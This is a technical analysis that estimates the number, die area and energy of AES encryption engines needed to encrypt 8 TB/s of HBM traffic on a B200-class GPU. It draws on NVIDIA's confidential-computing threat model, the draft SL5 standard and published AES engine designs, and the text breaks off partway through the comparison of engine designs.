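# The cost in die area, power and latency of AES engines for a GPU with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth

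## GPU memory, AES and counter mode

A data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) stores an AI model's weights, the numbers produced by training, in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. On NVIDIA's B200, up to 8 terabytes of unencrypted data move between the memory and the processor each second. The older H100 also moves this data unencrypted, at a lower speed. Encrypting it would take dedicated circuits for AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, between the processor and its memory. The question is how much silicon area and power those circuits would need, and how many nanoseconds they would add to each read.

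AES hardware has to grow with the data rate, and HBM is by far the fastest connection a GPU has. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* lists scaling fixed-function encryption units with bandwidth, without slowing the chip down, as one of the challenges. At least one GPU already encrypts its external memory, but the die area, power and latency needed to do so at 8 TB/s still have to be worked out.

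### What NVIDIA encrypts today

The H100 and B200 offer confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware hides a customer's data from the machine's operator. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes encryption engines on the paths in and out of the GPU that use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. AES-GCM combines counter mode (explained below) with an authentication tag, a short value computed from the data and a secret key and used to detect tampering.

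They write that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, but their account of the multi-GPU modes includes an exception. On Hopper, the H100's generation, traffic between GPUs over NVLink (NVIDIA's GPU-to-GPU link) is unencrypted, while Blackwell, the B200's generation, encrypts it. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encryption hardware runs at or near the link's full rate. Blackwell's NVLink carries 1.8 TB/s per GPU, counting both directions, so a B200 apparently already has enough encryption hardware to handle a bit over a fifth of its memory bandwidth.

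Tinfoil (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, says that data stays unencrypted in the GPU cores and HBM, and that a workload runs at almost full speed once its data is on the GPU. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reached the same conclusion about memory from outside NVIDIA, by instrumenting the open part of the H100's driver and piecing together patents and talks. They found that the H100 protects its memory by access control alone. Firewalls block outside access to a protected region, which can cover 90% of the memory, and the GPU wipes its memory before another customer gets it. These measures stop a malicious host computer but not a probe on the memory's wires.

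NVIDIA reports that inference with confidential computing switched on reaches up to 98% of normal speed. The design it measured keeps HBM in plaintext, so the figure can't be used to estimate the overhead of encrypting HBM.

The omission is deliberate. Nertney and Mandakolathur's threat model covers "basic physical attacks", in which an attacker inserts a recording device (an interposer) on a bus such as PCIe, which connects the CPU and GPU, but it excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". NVIDIA's earlier white paper on the H100 has the same exclusion, so the position has held for two generations. According to Gu and colleagues, the excluded attacks involve opening the GPU package and probing the connections between the GPU cores and HBM, which the threat model treats as highly impractical.

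There is a reasonable case for that judgement. Yang and Jog (2026), in *LÆGIS*, a design for faster confidential computing on GPUs, trust HBM for the same physical reasons. The memory dies sit inside the package and are connected by through-silicon vias (vertical wires running through the chips), so there is no exposed circuit-board trace to clip onto. Researchers have made this assumption since Graviton, an early proposal for secure GPU execution. Yang and Jog add that nobody has publicly shown a RowHammer attack, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, on a deployed server GPU with HBM. The known GPU case involved GDDR6, a memory type that sits outside the package. But RowHammer is a software attack, so the lack of a public demonstration is weak evidence that HBM is hard to probe. The absence of published probing attacks is also much better evidence that a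 dishonest technician couldn't probe HBM than that a state laboratory couldn't.

### What the draft SL5 standard requires

State laboratories are the adversary in the draft SL5 standard. Security Level 5 (SL5) is a term from a 2024 RAND report for security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The description "highly impractical" gives little assurance against such a team.

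Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection of compute cores and of accelerator memory wherever data exists unencrypted during computation, but they do not require encrypted HBM. Their detailed control on tamper resistance covers every place where confidential data exists in plaintext, not only the components that hold the chip's identity keys. Each organisation chooses the mechanism based on its threat model and risk assessment. The mechanism must detect tampering attempts, and the response may include erasing the sensitive data.

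Their list of features to write into purchase contracts for AI chips is more concrete:

- a hardware root of trust with its own identity
- memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls
- encryption of the interconnect
- verification of the code that runs
- attestation, a cryptographic proof of what the chip is and how it is configured
- tamper protection

Memory encryption is not on the list. The interconnect item gives NVLink and similar links as examples, and Thiergart and colleagues describe its purpose as protecting data between accelerators. Only a stretched reading of its phrase "chip-to-chip interconnects" would cover memory encryption, on the grounds that an HBM stack is a separate chip.

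Encrypting HBM is one possible way to reduce how much hardware needs tamper protection. If the memory holds only ciphertext, the protection can concentrate on the processor dies, which still need it because the cores compute on plaintext. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and they point out that security features have to go into a chip before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A cost estimate is therefore useful before anyone has decided to build the encryption.

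### AES

AES is a block cipher, which uses a key to reversibly scramble data in fixed blocks of 16 bytes (128 bits). The key can be 128, 192 or 256 bits long, and its length sets the number of rounds, which are repetitions of nearly the same scrambling step. A 128-bit key takes 10 rounds and a 256-bit key takes 14.

Picture the block as a grid of four by four bytes. The cipher first XORs a round key into the grid (XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ). Each round then does four things:

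1. It replaces every byte with another from a fixed table, the S-box.
2. It shifts the rows of the grid sideways by different amounts.
3. It mixes the four bytes in each column with one another. The last round skips this step.
4. It XORs in the next round key.

AES derives 11 round keys from a 128-bit main key and 15 from a 256-bit one. A memory key can stay the same for hours, in which case the chip can compute the round keys once and hold them in registers.

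Each AES round needs the output of the previous round, so extra circuitry cannot run all of a block's rounds at once, but it can process different blocks in parallel, at least in the modes that matter here. These constraints largely determine the speed, die area and power of AES hardware. A 256-bit key requires 1.4 times as many rounds as a 128-bit key, and so roughly 1.4 times the work per block.

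### Counter mode and direct encryption

A block cipher handles 16 bytes, and a memory holds billions of such blocks, so a system needs a rule for applying the cipher to each. In counter mode, AES never touches the data. It encrypts a label made from the block's address and a counter, and the result, called the pad, is XORed with the data:

$$C = P \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(\text{address} \,\|\, \text{counter})$$

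Here $P$ is a 16-byte block of plaintext, $C$ is the ciphertext that goes to memory, $K$ is the secret key, and the two bars mean that the address and the counter are concatenated into one 128-bit input. XORing the ciphertext with the same pad recovers the plaintext. With four bits of data, 0110, and a pad of 1010, the ciphertext is 1100, and 1100 XOR 1010 gives back 0110. Reads and writes therefore both run AES in the forward direction, so the chip needs no circuits for the inverse cipher.

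A GPU with 180 GB of memory has about 11 billion 16-byte blocks. Numbering them all takes 34 bits of the 128-bit label, which leaves 94 bits for the counter.

The address gives every location its own pad, and the counter gives a location a new pad each time the GPU writes to it. Both are there to enforce one rule: no pad may serve twice. Yang and Jog give the reason in a line of algebra. If two plaintexts share a pad, then

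$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

If two plaintexts are encrypted with the same pad, an eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertexts to cancel the pad and get the XOR of the plaintexts without the key. An eavesdropper who knows one plaintext can then compute the other.

Direct encryption passes the data itself through the cipher. The common form for memory is AES-XTS, which Intel's TDX uses for private memory on server CPUs. In simplified form it is

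$$C = \mathrm{AES}_{K_1}(P \oplus T) \oplus T$$

where $T$ is a value derived from the address and a second key. AES-XTS stores no counters, which is a real attraction. The price is that writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can see when a value returns to what it was before. Reading also requires the inverse cipher, and AES cannot begin decrypting until the data has arrived. In counter mode the input to AES is only an address and a counter, so the pad can be under way while the memory is still fetching the data.

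Neither mode is enough against an attacker who can write to the memory as well as read it. Counter mode is especially weak because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext without being detected. The usual remedy is an authentication tag for each cache line (a unit of 64 or 128 bytes), plus a tree of further values that lets the processor detect when an attacker restores an old line together with its old tag. The counters, tags and tree nodes are called the security metadata, and they take up space and bandwidth. As Yang and Jog note, Intel's SGX, an earlier scheme for CPUs, reserves 25% of its protected memory for them. Encrypting 8 TB/s of data therefore keeps it confidential, but protecting it against tampering through the memory takes additional space and bandwidth.

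### Engines and pipelines

An AES engine is a hardware block that encrypts 16-byte blocks with AES. There are two basic ways to build one.

An iterative engine is small because it has the circuitry for only one round and reuses it for every round of a block. At one round per clock cycle, a block under a 128-bit key occupies the engine for at least 10 cycles, and the next block has to wait, so the engine is slow.

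A pipelined engine has separate hardware for every round, with registers in between, so it can work on a different block in each round at the same time. Each block still takes ten cycles or more to get through, but a new one enters every cycle and, once the pipeline is full, a finished one leaves every cycle. The engine therefore produces 16 bytes per cycle. It needs about ten times the round circuitry of an engine with hardware for one round when the key is 128 bits, and about fourteen times when the key is 256 bits.

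The pipeline thus increases throughput, the amount of data processed per second, but does not reduce latency, the time one block takes. Adding engines in parallel has the same effect. A GPU could have enough AES hardware for its full memory bandwidth, and every read would still have to wait for the pipeline.

### HBM and where the engines would go

An HBM stack is several memory dies on top of a base die that connects them to the processor. The stack sits a few millimetres from the GPU on a shared layer of fine wiring. Because the wires are short, it is practical to have a great many of them. A stack of HBM3E, the version in the B200, has 1,024 data wires that each carry about 8 gigabits per second, or about 1 TB/s in total.

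The 1,024 wires form 16 channels of 64 wires, and each channel splits into two pseudo-channels of 32 wires. A pseudo-channel is the smallest part of the interface that has its own addresses. The two in a channel share command wires, but each carries out its own reads and writes. One access moves eight bits over each of the 32 wires, for a total of 32 bytes, or two AES blocks.

On the GPU die, memory controllers receive requests from the last-level cache, put them in order and drive the wires to the stacks. The GPU spreads neighbouring addresses over the channels to keep them all busy. The memory controllers are the natural place for AES engines, and Yang and Jog describe memory encryption engines on existing processors as part of the memory controller. Data would leave the GPU die as ciphertext and stay encrypted in the wiring, the base die and the memory cells. The caches, registers and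 cores would still work with plaintext.

Memory encryption would still leave a gap between the B200's two processor dies. They are joined inside the package by a link that NVIDIA rates at 10 TB/s, and a weight that one die reads from the other's memory would cross that link after decryption. An attacker able to probe the package might target the link instead. Encrypting it would take hardware in addition to what 8 TB/s of memory traffic needs.

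### The reference GPU

The calculations need one fixed chip. It follows NVIDIA's published specifications for the B200, except for the die area, which is an assumption.

| Property | Reference GPU |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s peak, reads and writes together |
| Memory | 8 stacks of HBM3E, about 1 TB/s each |
| Pseudo-channels | 256, about 31 GB/s each |
| Processor dies | 2, taken as 800 mm² each |
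| Transistors | 208 billion across both dies |
| Process node | TSMC 4NP, in the 4 nm class |
| Power limit | 1,000 W |

NVIDIA describes the two dies only as "reticle-limited", meaning as large as a lithography machine can expose at once. That limit is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², so the figure of 800 mm² per die is at most about 7% too low. The 1,000 W figure applies to the B200 on eight-GPU boards. The version that NVIDIA pairs with its Grace CPU may draw up to 1,200 W, so the same encryption power would be a slightly smaller share of the total.

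HBM reads and writes share the same data wires, so the AES engines have to handle at most 8 TB/s of reads and writes combined.

Memory bandwidth is usually given in bytes per second, with a capital B, while designers of AES hardware usually quote bits per second. The two are easy to confuse, which gives an error of a factor of eight. 8 TB/s is 64 Tb/s, or 64,000 Gb/s. The 64 TB/s that NVIDIA quotes for the DGX B200 is in bytes, and is the combined bandwidth of the machine's eight GPUs.

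### Rubin

CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the memory bandwidth of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as 22 TB/s, 2.8 times Blackwell's. SemiAnalysis treats 22 TB/s as NVIDIA's target and expects the first shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s, because memory suppliers are struggling with wire speeds well above those in the HBM4 specification. According to Wccftech, the chip again has two reticle-sized dies and eight places for HBM, with 288 GB of HBM4. AES engines would therefore have to process nearly three times the data on a chip of about the same area. VentureBeat puts the total memory bandwidth of AMD's 72-GPU Helios rack at 1.4 petabytes per second, which is about 19 TB/s per GPU.

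NVIDIA has not said outright whether Rubin encrypts its HBM. It advertises confidential computing across a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs, and says that this protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". It also says that confidential computing in general "encrypts and protects data during execution". Neither phrase necessarily means that data in HBM is encrypted. NVIDIA could also say that the H100 "protects" memory, because it controls access to it, but the data there is plaintext. NVIDIA also uses the "encrypts" line for Hopper and Blackwell. Rubin's HBM is probably still unencrypted, since NVIDIA would probably advertise AES on 22 TB/s of memory traffic.

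## How many engines 8 TB/s requires

At 8 TB/s, the reference GPU moves 500 billion 16-byte blocks in or out of memory every second, or 500 every nanosecond. A pipelined engine with a 1 GHz clock accepts one block per nanosecond, so 500 of them would keep up. The general formula is

$$N = \frac{B}{w \times f \times u}$$

where $N$ is the number of engines, $B$ is the bandwidth in bytes per second, $w$ is the number of bytes an engine accepts per clock cycle, $f$ is its clock frequency, and $u$ is its utilisation, the fraction of cycles in which it actually accepts a block when the memory is busy. A pipelined engine has $w = 16$. If it never misses a cycle, the reference GPU needs 500 engines at 1 GHz, 334 at 1.5 GHz or 250 at 2 GHz. If each engine misses a tenth of its cycles, the 250 become 278.

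Yuan, Yudha and colleagues did the same calculation in *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* for a simulated GPU based on Volta, NVIDIA's 2017 architecture. Their engines run at the memory clock of 850 MHz, so each processes 13.6 GB/s. The simulated GPU has 32 memory controllers and 868 GB/s of bandwidth, which 64 engines, two per controller, are just enough to cover. They also tried one engine per controller, which slowed few of their benchmarks because security metadata was already the bottleneck. At 850 MHz, the reference GPU would need 589 engines.

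For Rubin at its original 22 TB/s, the formula gives about 690 engines at 2 GHz. NVIDIA's specifications for the 72-GPU rack now list 19.2 TB/s per GPU, close to what SemiAnalysis expected. At that bandwidth, each GPU needs 600 engines. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian news report from November 2026, says that the bandwidth of the eight-GPU version fell further, from 176 to 130 TB/s for the whole machine. That is about 16 TB/s per GPU, which requires 508 engines.

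Key length does not change the number of pipelined engines required. A 256-bit key needs four more rounds than a 128-bit key, which lengthens the pipeline, but a new block still enters every cycle, so $w$ stays at 16.

The number of iterative engines needed depends on the key length. At one round per cycle and 2 GHz, the reference GPU would need 2,500 of these engines with a 128-bit key and 3,500 with a 256-bit key.

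### Fitting the engines to the memory channels

The formula assumes that any engine can process any block, which isn't realistic on a chip of this size. HBM has to sit right beside the processor, along two of its edges, as Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, and the memory controllers are spread along those edges too. Sending blocks across the die to any free engine would take a lot of wiring. Placing some engines at each controller is more practical, but each group then has to keep up with its own channels.

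The reference GPU has eight stacks with 32 pseudo-channels each, for a total of 256. JEDEC, which publishes the HBM3 standard, gives 32 per stack in an announcement carried by Design & Reuse. *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3* (Murdock, 2022), written for Synopsys, which sells HBM3 controller designs, gives the same figure. HBM3E has faster wires but the same layout, according to *HBM*, an undated presentation on GPU memory.

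NVIDIA says in an article that Blackwell Ultra, a later version of the chip with the same 8 TB/s, has eight stacks and 8,192 data wires, which makes 256 groups of 32. In a correction at the end of the article, NVIDIA refers to "12 HBM stacks", but it almost certainly means the 12 memory dies in each stack, since 12 stacks would have 12,288 wires. TechInsights, a chip-analysis firm, also reports eight stacks on the first Blackwell data-centre chip, according to Semiconductor Digest.

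Each pseudo-channel therefore carries up to 31.25 GB/s, which a pipelined engine matches at 1.95 GHz. At that clock speed or higher, one engine per pseudo-channel is enough, so the GPU needs 256 engines, six more than the 250 from the formula.

Murdock's description of HBM3 suggests that 1.95 GHz is a plausible clock for this part of the chip. When the data wires run at 6.4 Gb/s, the controller can run at a quarter of that rate, 1.6 GHz. Each of a pseudo-channel's 32 wires then carries four bits per controller cycle, which makes 128 bits, exactly one AES block. The reference GPU's wires run at about 7.8 Gb/s, and a quarter of that is 1.95 GHz.

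However, NVIDIA does not publish the clock of its memory controllers, and Murdock presents the quarter-rate arrangement as a way to minimise latency, which designers need not use. A controller could instead run at half that speed and handle two blocks per cycle, so each pseudo-channel would need two engines. The engines could also run on a faster clock than the controller, though passing data between two clocks usually adds a few cycles.

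If every pseudo-channel has its own engines, each needs two at clocks between 0.98 and 1.95 GHz, so the count doubles to 512 as soon as the clock drops below 1.95 GHz. Sharing engines between neighbouring pseudo-channels avoids much of this increase. NVIDIA lists 16 memory controllers on Blackwell Ultra, each 512 bits wide, so one controller serves 16 pseudo-channels and could feed one set of engines shared by all 16. The table assumes that the B200 has the same arrangement.

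| Engine clock | Minimum from the formula | Separate engines for each pseudo-channel | Pairs of pseudo-channels share engines | All 16 on a controller share engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GHz | 500 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| 1.5 GHz | 334 | 512 | 384 | 336 |
| 1.9 GHz | 264 | 512 | 384 | 272 |
| 2.0 GHz | 250 | 256 | 256 | 256 |

Sharing engines requires switches in the controller to send each address and counter to a free engine and return the pad to the right pseudo-channel. It also makes the wires longer. At 1.5 GHz, sharing still seems worthwhile because it saves up to 176 engines. At 1.9 GHz, it is simpler to give each pseudo-channel one engine and accept slightly less than the peak. Those 256 engines process 7.8 TB/s, less than 3% below the maximum, which is too small a gap to justify doubling the number of engines.

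Rubin's pseudo-channels are a worse fit for the engines' throughput. HBM4 has 32 channels per stack with two pseudo-channels each, according to Semiconductor Digest, so eight stacks have 512 pseudo-channels. At 19.2 TB/s, each pseudo-channel carries 37.5 GB/s, which a single engine could handle only at 2.34 GHz. At 2 GHz, giving each pseudo-channel its own engines would take 1,024 engines. Sharing engines between pairs of pseudo-channels would reduce that to 768, and reaching the minimum of 600 requires sharing them across a whole stack. Using one engine per pseudo-channel at 2 GHz would limit memory bandwidth to 16.4 TB/s, a loss of 15%.

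### Reads, writes and other traffic

Reads and writes share the 8 TB/s, and in counter mode the same engine can generate pads for either, so supporting both does not require twice as many engines.

Direct encryption with AES-XTS needs the inverse cipher for reads. Reads alone or writes alone can use the full 8 TB/s for a while, so a chip with separate encryption and decryption engines would need 250 of each at 2 GHz. Engines that can both encrypt and decrypt would avoid the doubling, but each would need more circuitry.

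Small writes don't change the number of engines needed either. Murdock notes that HBM3 dropped the signal that let a processor write part of a 32-byte packet. To change four bytes, the controller has to read 32, merge in the new ones and write 32 back. In counter mode this takes four runs of AES, two for the read and two for the write. It also occupies the wires for two full accesses, so the number of AES runs per byte transferred is the same as for any other access.

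Error correction could add AES work if the controller computed the check bits before encrypting the data. HBM3 carries two bytes of check bits with every 32 bytes of data, on extra wires that the 8 TB/s doesn't include. Check bits computed from the plaintext would leak information about it, so the controller would have to encrypt them too, and each 34-byte access would need three AES blocks instead of two. Check bits computed from the ciphertext need no encryption.

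Encrypting the link between the two processor dies would take twice as many engines as encrypting the same bandwidth to memory. An HBM stack stores the ciphertext it receives, but a processor die has to decrypt whatever the other die sends, so every byte would need AES twice, once on each die. If NVIDIA's figure of 10 TB/s for the link counts both directions together, encrypting it would take 625 engines at 2 GHz, two and a half times as many as the memory needs.

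### Peak and sustained traffic

Real programs never quite reach 8 TB/s. Memory cells leak charge, so the chip has to pause regularly to refresh them, and switching between rows also takes time. If actual traffic stays well below the peak, fewer or slower engines might be enough.

AI inference comes closer to the peak bandwidth than most work does. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Patel and colleagues describe how the GPU rereads the weights and the stored results for earlier tokens to produce each new one, and they conclude that memory bandwidth, not computing power, limits most inference with large language models. The AES engines would therefore be busy for hours at a time, and having too few of them would slow text generation.

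There is little evidence on how close GPUs get to their peak bandwidth. *HBM* estimates that an H200, the H100's successor with faster memory, achieves about 82% of its peak when reading long runs of data and about 30% when reading scattered 32-byte pieces. The presentation gives no measurements to support these figures, and its worked example of reading model weights comes to about 92%. The lower estimate also subtracts 6% for error correction, which is doubtful because HBM3 has separate wires for the check bits. In simulations by Yuan and colleagues, the most demanding benchmark used 83% of the bandwidth, but none of the benchmarks was a language model.

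If 82% is right, 205 engines at 2 GHz would be enough on average, or the GPU could keep one engine per pseudo-channel and run all 256 at 1.6 GHz. At 92%, it would need 230 engines at 2 GHz or 256 at about 1.8 GHz. Either saving depends on queues that can hold requests during bursts, when the wires run at full speed, and let the engines catch up in the pauses. With engines sized for the average, software that used the memory more efficiently would gain nothing on the encrypted GPU. Designing for the full 8 TB/s is safer and requires at most about a fifth more engines.

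Uneven traffic is a bigger problem for a design that relies on averages. GPUs spread addresses over the channels, but some access patterns still concentrate on a few of them. Engines sized for each pseudo-channel's peak don't slow this traffic further, because a pseudo-channel can't deliver more than 31.25 GB/s and its engine can handle that rate. Engines elsewhere on the chip sit idle. A shared set of engines is equally safe if it can handle the combined peak of all the pseudo-channels it serves, as in the table above. If the designer sized it for 82% of that peak, one overloaded controller could fall behind while engines elsewhere on the chip were unused.

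### What authentication tags add

So far the engines only make pads to keep the data confidential. Making authentication tags can add to their work. In AES-GCM, which NVIDIA already uses on the paths in and out of the GPU, the hardware first combines the ciphertext blocks into a single 16-byte value by repeatedly multiplying by a secret number. This takes dedicated multipliers but no AES. The hardware then XORs that value with one more pad to make the tag, so that an observer can't work back from the tags to the secret number. The extra pad takes one more run of AES.

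If a tag covers $n$ blocks, AES has to run $n + 1$ times instead of $n$ times, so the number of engines grows by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{1}{n}$$

A 32-byte access contains two AES blocks. With a tag on every access, AES runs three times instead of twice, which requires 50% more engines. With one tag per 64 bytes, the increase is 25%.

| Data covered by one tag | AES runs | Minimum at 2 GHz | All 16 pseudo-channels on a controller share engines |
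|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 2 per 32 bytes | 250 | 256 |
| 32 bytes | 3 per 32 bytes | 375 | 384 |
| 64 bytes | 5 per 64 bytes | 313 | 320 |
| 128 bytes | 9 per 128 bytes | 282 | 288 |

Adding a tag to every 32 bytes also means that a single engine would need a 2.93 GHz clock to keep up with one pseudo-channel. At 2 GHz, each pseudo-channel would need two engines, 512 in total, unless neighbouring pseudo-channels shared them.

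Larger units require fewer engines but can waste bandwidth. GPU programs often need only 32 bytes at a time, but checking a tag requires all the data it covers, so with 128-byte units the GPU has to fetch the other 96 bytes as well. In the design that Yuan and colleagues simulated, a cache line has 128 bytes but each memory access fetches only a quarter of it. They therefore split an 8-byte tag into four 2-byte tags, one for each quarter. A random forgery has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing a 2-byte tag check. For model weights, which the GPU mostly reads in long runs, one full-sized tag per 128 bytes would waste little bandwidth.

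Only GCM and similar schemes need the extra AES runs. Yuan and colleagues compute their tags in separate pipelined hardware, so the 64 AES engines in their design only make pads. This requires no extra AES engines, but the separate hardware takes up die area.

GCM needs 50% more engines only in the worst case, because tags usually take bandwidth away from data. If an 8-byte tag travels over the data wires with every 32 bytes of data, the 8 TB/s consists of 6.4 TB/s of data and 1.6 TB/s of tags. AES then runs 600 billion times a second, compared with 500 billion without tags, and 300 engines at 2 GHz are enough. The GPU needs the full 375 only if the tags reach the processor some other way, such as over the wires meant for error correction, which have room for two bytes per access.

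## What one AES engine costs in published designs

With one engine per pseudo-channel, the reference GPU needs 256 pipelined engines running at about 2 GHz. Their total die area and power depend on the size and energy use of each engine. Published engines range from about 1,900 gates to almost 80,000, and the energy they use to encrypt one bit ranges from about 0.5 to more than 37 picojoules.

A circuit's gate count is its area divided by the area of a simple two-input logic gate in the same manufacturing process. It allows a rough comparison of the sizes of circuits made in different processes, although circuits with the same gate count can run at very different speeds.

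### Serial, round-parallel and pipelined engines

An iterative engine runs every round on the same hardware, and a designer can shrink it further by building only part of a round. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compares two iterative engines of different sizes with a pipelined one.

The smallest AES engine is a serial one, which processes one byte at a time. *An Energy-Efficient Reconfigurable DTLS Cryptographic Engine for Securing Internet-of-Things Applications* (Banerjee, Wright and colleagues, 2019) describes one with a single S-box. It updates the data and the round key in separate cycles, so each round takes 32 cycles. The ten rounds take 320 of the 336 cycles needed for a block, and the other 16 are probably for loading it.

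A round-parallel engine processes all 16 bytes of a block at once. Banerjee and colleagues describe a version with 20 S-boxes, 16 for the data and four for the next round key. It completes one round per cycle and takes 11 cycles per block, probably because the first key XOR has a cycle of its own.

A pipelined engine has a copy of this hardware for every round, so it accepts a block every cycle.

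The first three columns of figures below come from Xuan and colleagues. The last two are derived from them and show what it takes to encrypt one block per cycle with each type of engine.

| Engine | Cycles per block | Gates | Energy per block | Engines for one block per cycle | Total gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 1 | 78,800 | 165 pJ | 1 | 78,800 |
| Round-parallel | 11 | 9,200 | 195 pJ | 11 | 101,200 |
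| Serial | 336 | 3,000 | 768 pJ | 336 | 1,008,000 |

The largest engine therefore needs the fewest gates for its throughput. Matching that throughput takes 28% more gates with round-parallel engines and almost 13 times as many with serial engines.

The serial engine is a third of the size of the round-parallel one but 30 times slower. It uses less logic, but it still has to store 128 bits of data and 128 bits of key. Storing one bit takes about as much area as five or six gates, so storage accounts for roughly 1,400 of the engine's 3,000 gates. The serial engine also uses nearly four times the energy per block, because its registers and control logic keep switching for 336 cycles.

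The gap between the round-parallel and pipelined engines has two causes. The round-parallel engine takes 11 cycles to do ten rounds, so it completes 9% fewer rounds per cycle than one stage of a ten-stage pipeline. It is also about 17% larger than the average pipeline stage, which has 7,880 gates. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2022) show what some of the extra hardware does. An iterative engine needs a multiplexer to feed either a new block or the previous round's result into the round logic. It also has to skip the column-mixing step in the last round and supply a different key in every cycle. Each pipeline stage always does the same round with the same key, so it doesn't need this extra hardware.

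### When a smaller engine is the better choice

Xuan and colleagues nevertheless prefer the round-parallel engine because it offers fairly high bandwidth for a small area. That makes sense for the chips they have in mind. One of the two accelerators they simulate resembles a phone's AI processor, with 10 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a 2.75 GHz clock. Three round-parallel engines, with 27,600 gates in total, could encrypt 12 GB/s at that clock. A pipelined engine could encrypt 44 GB/s, but it would take 78,800 gates and be idle more than three quarters of the time.

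Their other accelerator, based on Google's first TPU (its in-house AI chip), has 20 GB/s of bandwidth and a 1 GHz clock. It would need 14 round-parallel engines (128,800 gates) or two pipelined ones (157,600 gates). The smallest combination is one pipelined engine and three round-parallel ones, at 106,400 gates. Xuan and colleagues' own design avoids adding engines by deriving several pads from one run of AES.

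Eight round-parallel engines take less area than one pipelined engine, but nine take more. Eight process a total of 11.6 bytes per cycle. A pseudo-channel on the reference GPU needs 16 bytes per cycle at 1.95 GHz, so the preference for the smaller engine doesn't apply to a chip with this much bandwidth.

Small engines could still supplement a pipelined one. If the clock were only 1.5 GHz, each pseudo-channel would need 20.8 bytes per cycle, more than one pipelined engine can provide. Adding four round-parallel engines would take 115,600 gates per pseudo-channel, 27% fewer than a second pipelined engine would.

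*SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which describes a tool for designing accelerators with encrypted memory, reached a similar conclusion about serial engines by simulation. A small accelerator performed about as well with 30 serial AES-GCM engines as with one round-parallel engine, but the serial engines took about ten times the area. The paper concluded that a moderate number of faster engines is often better than many slow ones.

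Designers of small chips worry about the area of pipelined AES engines. Three of these engines and their hardware for authentication tags have 416,700 gates in total, about 35% as many as the logic of Eyeriss, a low-power research accelerator. A GPU die of 800 mm² has room for far more gates.

### Where the gate counts come from

The three engines in the comparison are older than the 2026 paper suggests. Lee and colleagues published the same gate counts and energies in 2023. Both papers credit Banerjee's 2017 MIT master's thesis, *Energy-efficient protocols and hardware architectures for transport layer security*, which is about securing small internet-connected sensors. Lee and colleagues also credit a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues on a serial engine.

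Later papers give the figures for newer processes. Lee and colleagues normalise the areas to 40 nm using gate counts, and Xuan and colleagues use the thesis's engines to plot area and power at 28 nm. The original process was most likely 65 nm. Banerjee and colleagues' 2019 paper compares the same two iterative designs, an 11-cycle and a 336-cycle engine, in a low-power 65 nm process at 1.2 volts. Its figures come from simulation after synthesis, the step in which software turns a design into a list of gates. Synthesis comes before layout, so it only estimates the wiring.

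In the 2019 paper, the round-parallel engine is 4.6 times as energy-efficient as the serial one, but the figures from Lee and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues give a ratio of 3.9. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the designs or different simulation runs. The difference is too small to affect the comparison between engine types.

Banerjee and colleagues also fabricated a chip containing the round-parallel engine, which provides a partial check on the simulated figures. After layout, the engine had 10,600 gates, 15% more than the 9,200 in the comparison. Its measured energy was 4.08 pJ per bit at 0.8 volts, while the simulated figure was 1.52 pJ per bit (195 pJ per block).

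The difference in energy is larger than it looks, because a lower voltage should save energy. Switching energy is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so if the simulated figure is for 1.2 volts, it corresponds to about 0.7 pJ per bit at 0.8 volts, and the measured figure is six times that. Much of the excess is probably leakage, the current that transistors draw even when they aren't switching. Banerjee and colleagues note that their measurement includes leakage from the entire chip, since the other parts had no clock but still had power. They quote the chip's main results at 16 MHz, where a block takes almost 700 nanoseconds, so leakage has a long time to add up. An engine at 2 GHz would have far less leakage per block. The measured energy is therefore too high for estimating a GPU engine, and the simulated energy may be too low because it leaves out some of the wiring.

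Clock speed is a more serious problem for the gate counts. The thesis was about sensors, and Lee and colleagues assume a 100 MHz clock in one of their performance models. At such speeds, synthesis software can use the smallest gates available. Reaching 2 GHz in the same process would require larger, faster gates or splitting each round into two shorter stages. Splitting all ten rounds would add 1,280 bits of storage, or about 7,000 gates, which is 9% of the pipelined engine. Larger gates could add much more. The faster transistors in a 4 nm process would offset some of this increase.

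### Intel's 45 nm accelerator

*53 Gbps native GF(24)2 composite-field AES-encrypt/decrypt accelerator for content-protection* (Mathew, Sheikh and colleagues, 2011) describes an engine that Intel fabricated for protecting media content on high-performance processors. Its measured throughput was 53 Gb/s with a 128-bit key, 44 Gb/s with a 192-bit key and 38 Gb/s with a 256-bit key. It drew 125 mW at 1.1 volts, or 2.4 pJ per bit with a 128-bit key.

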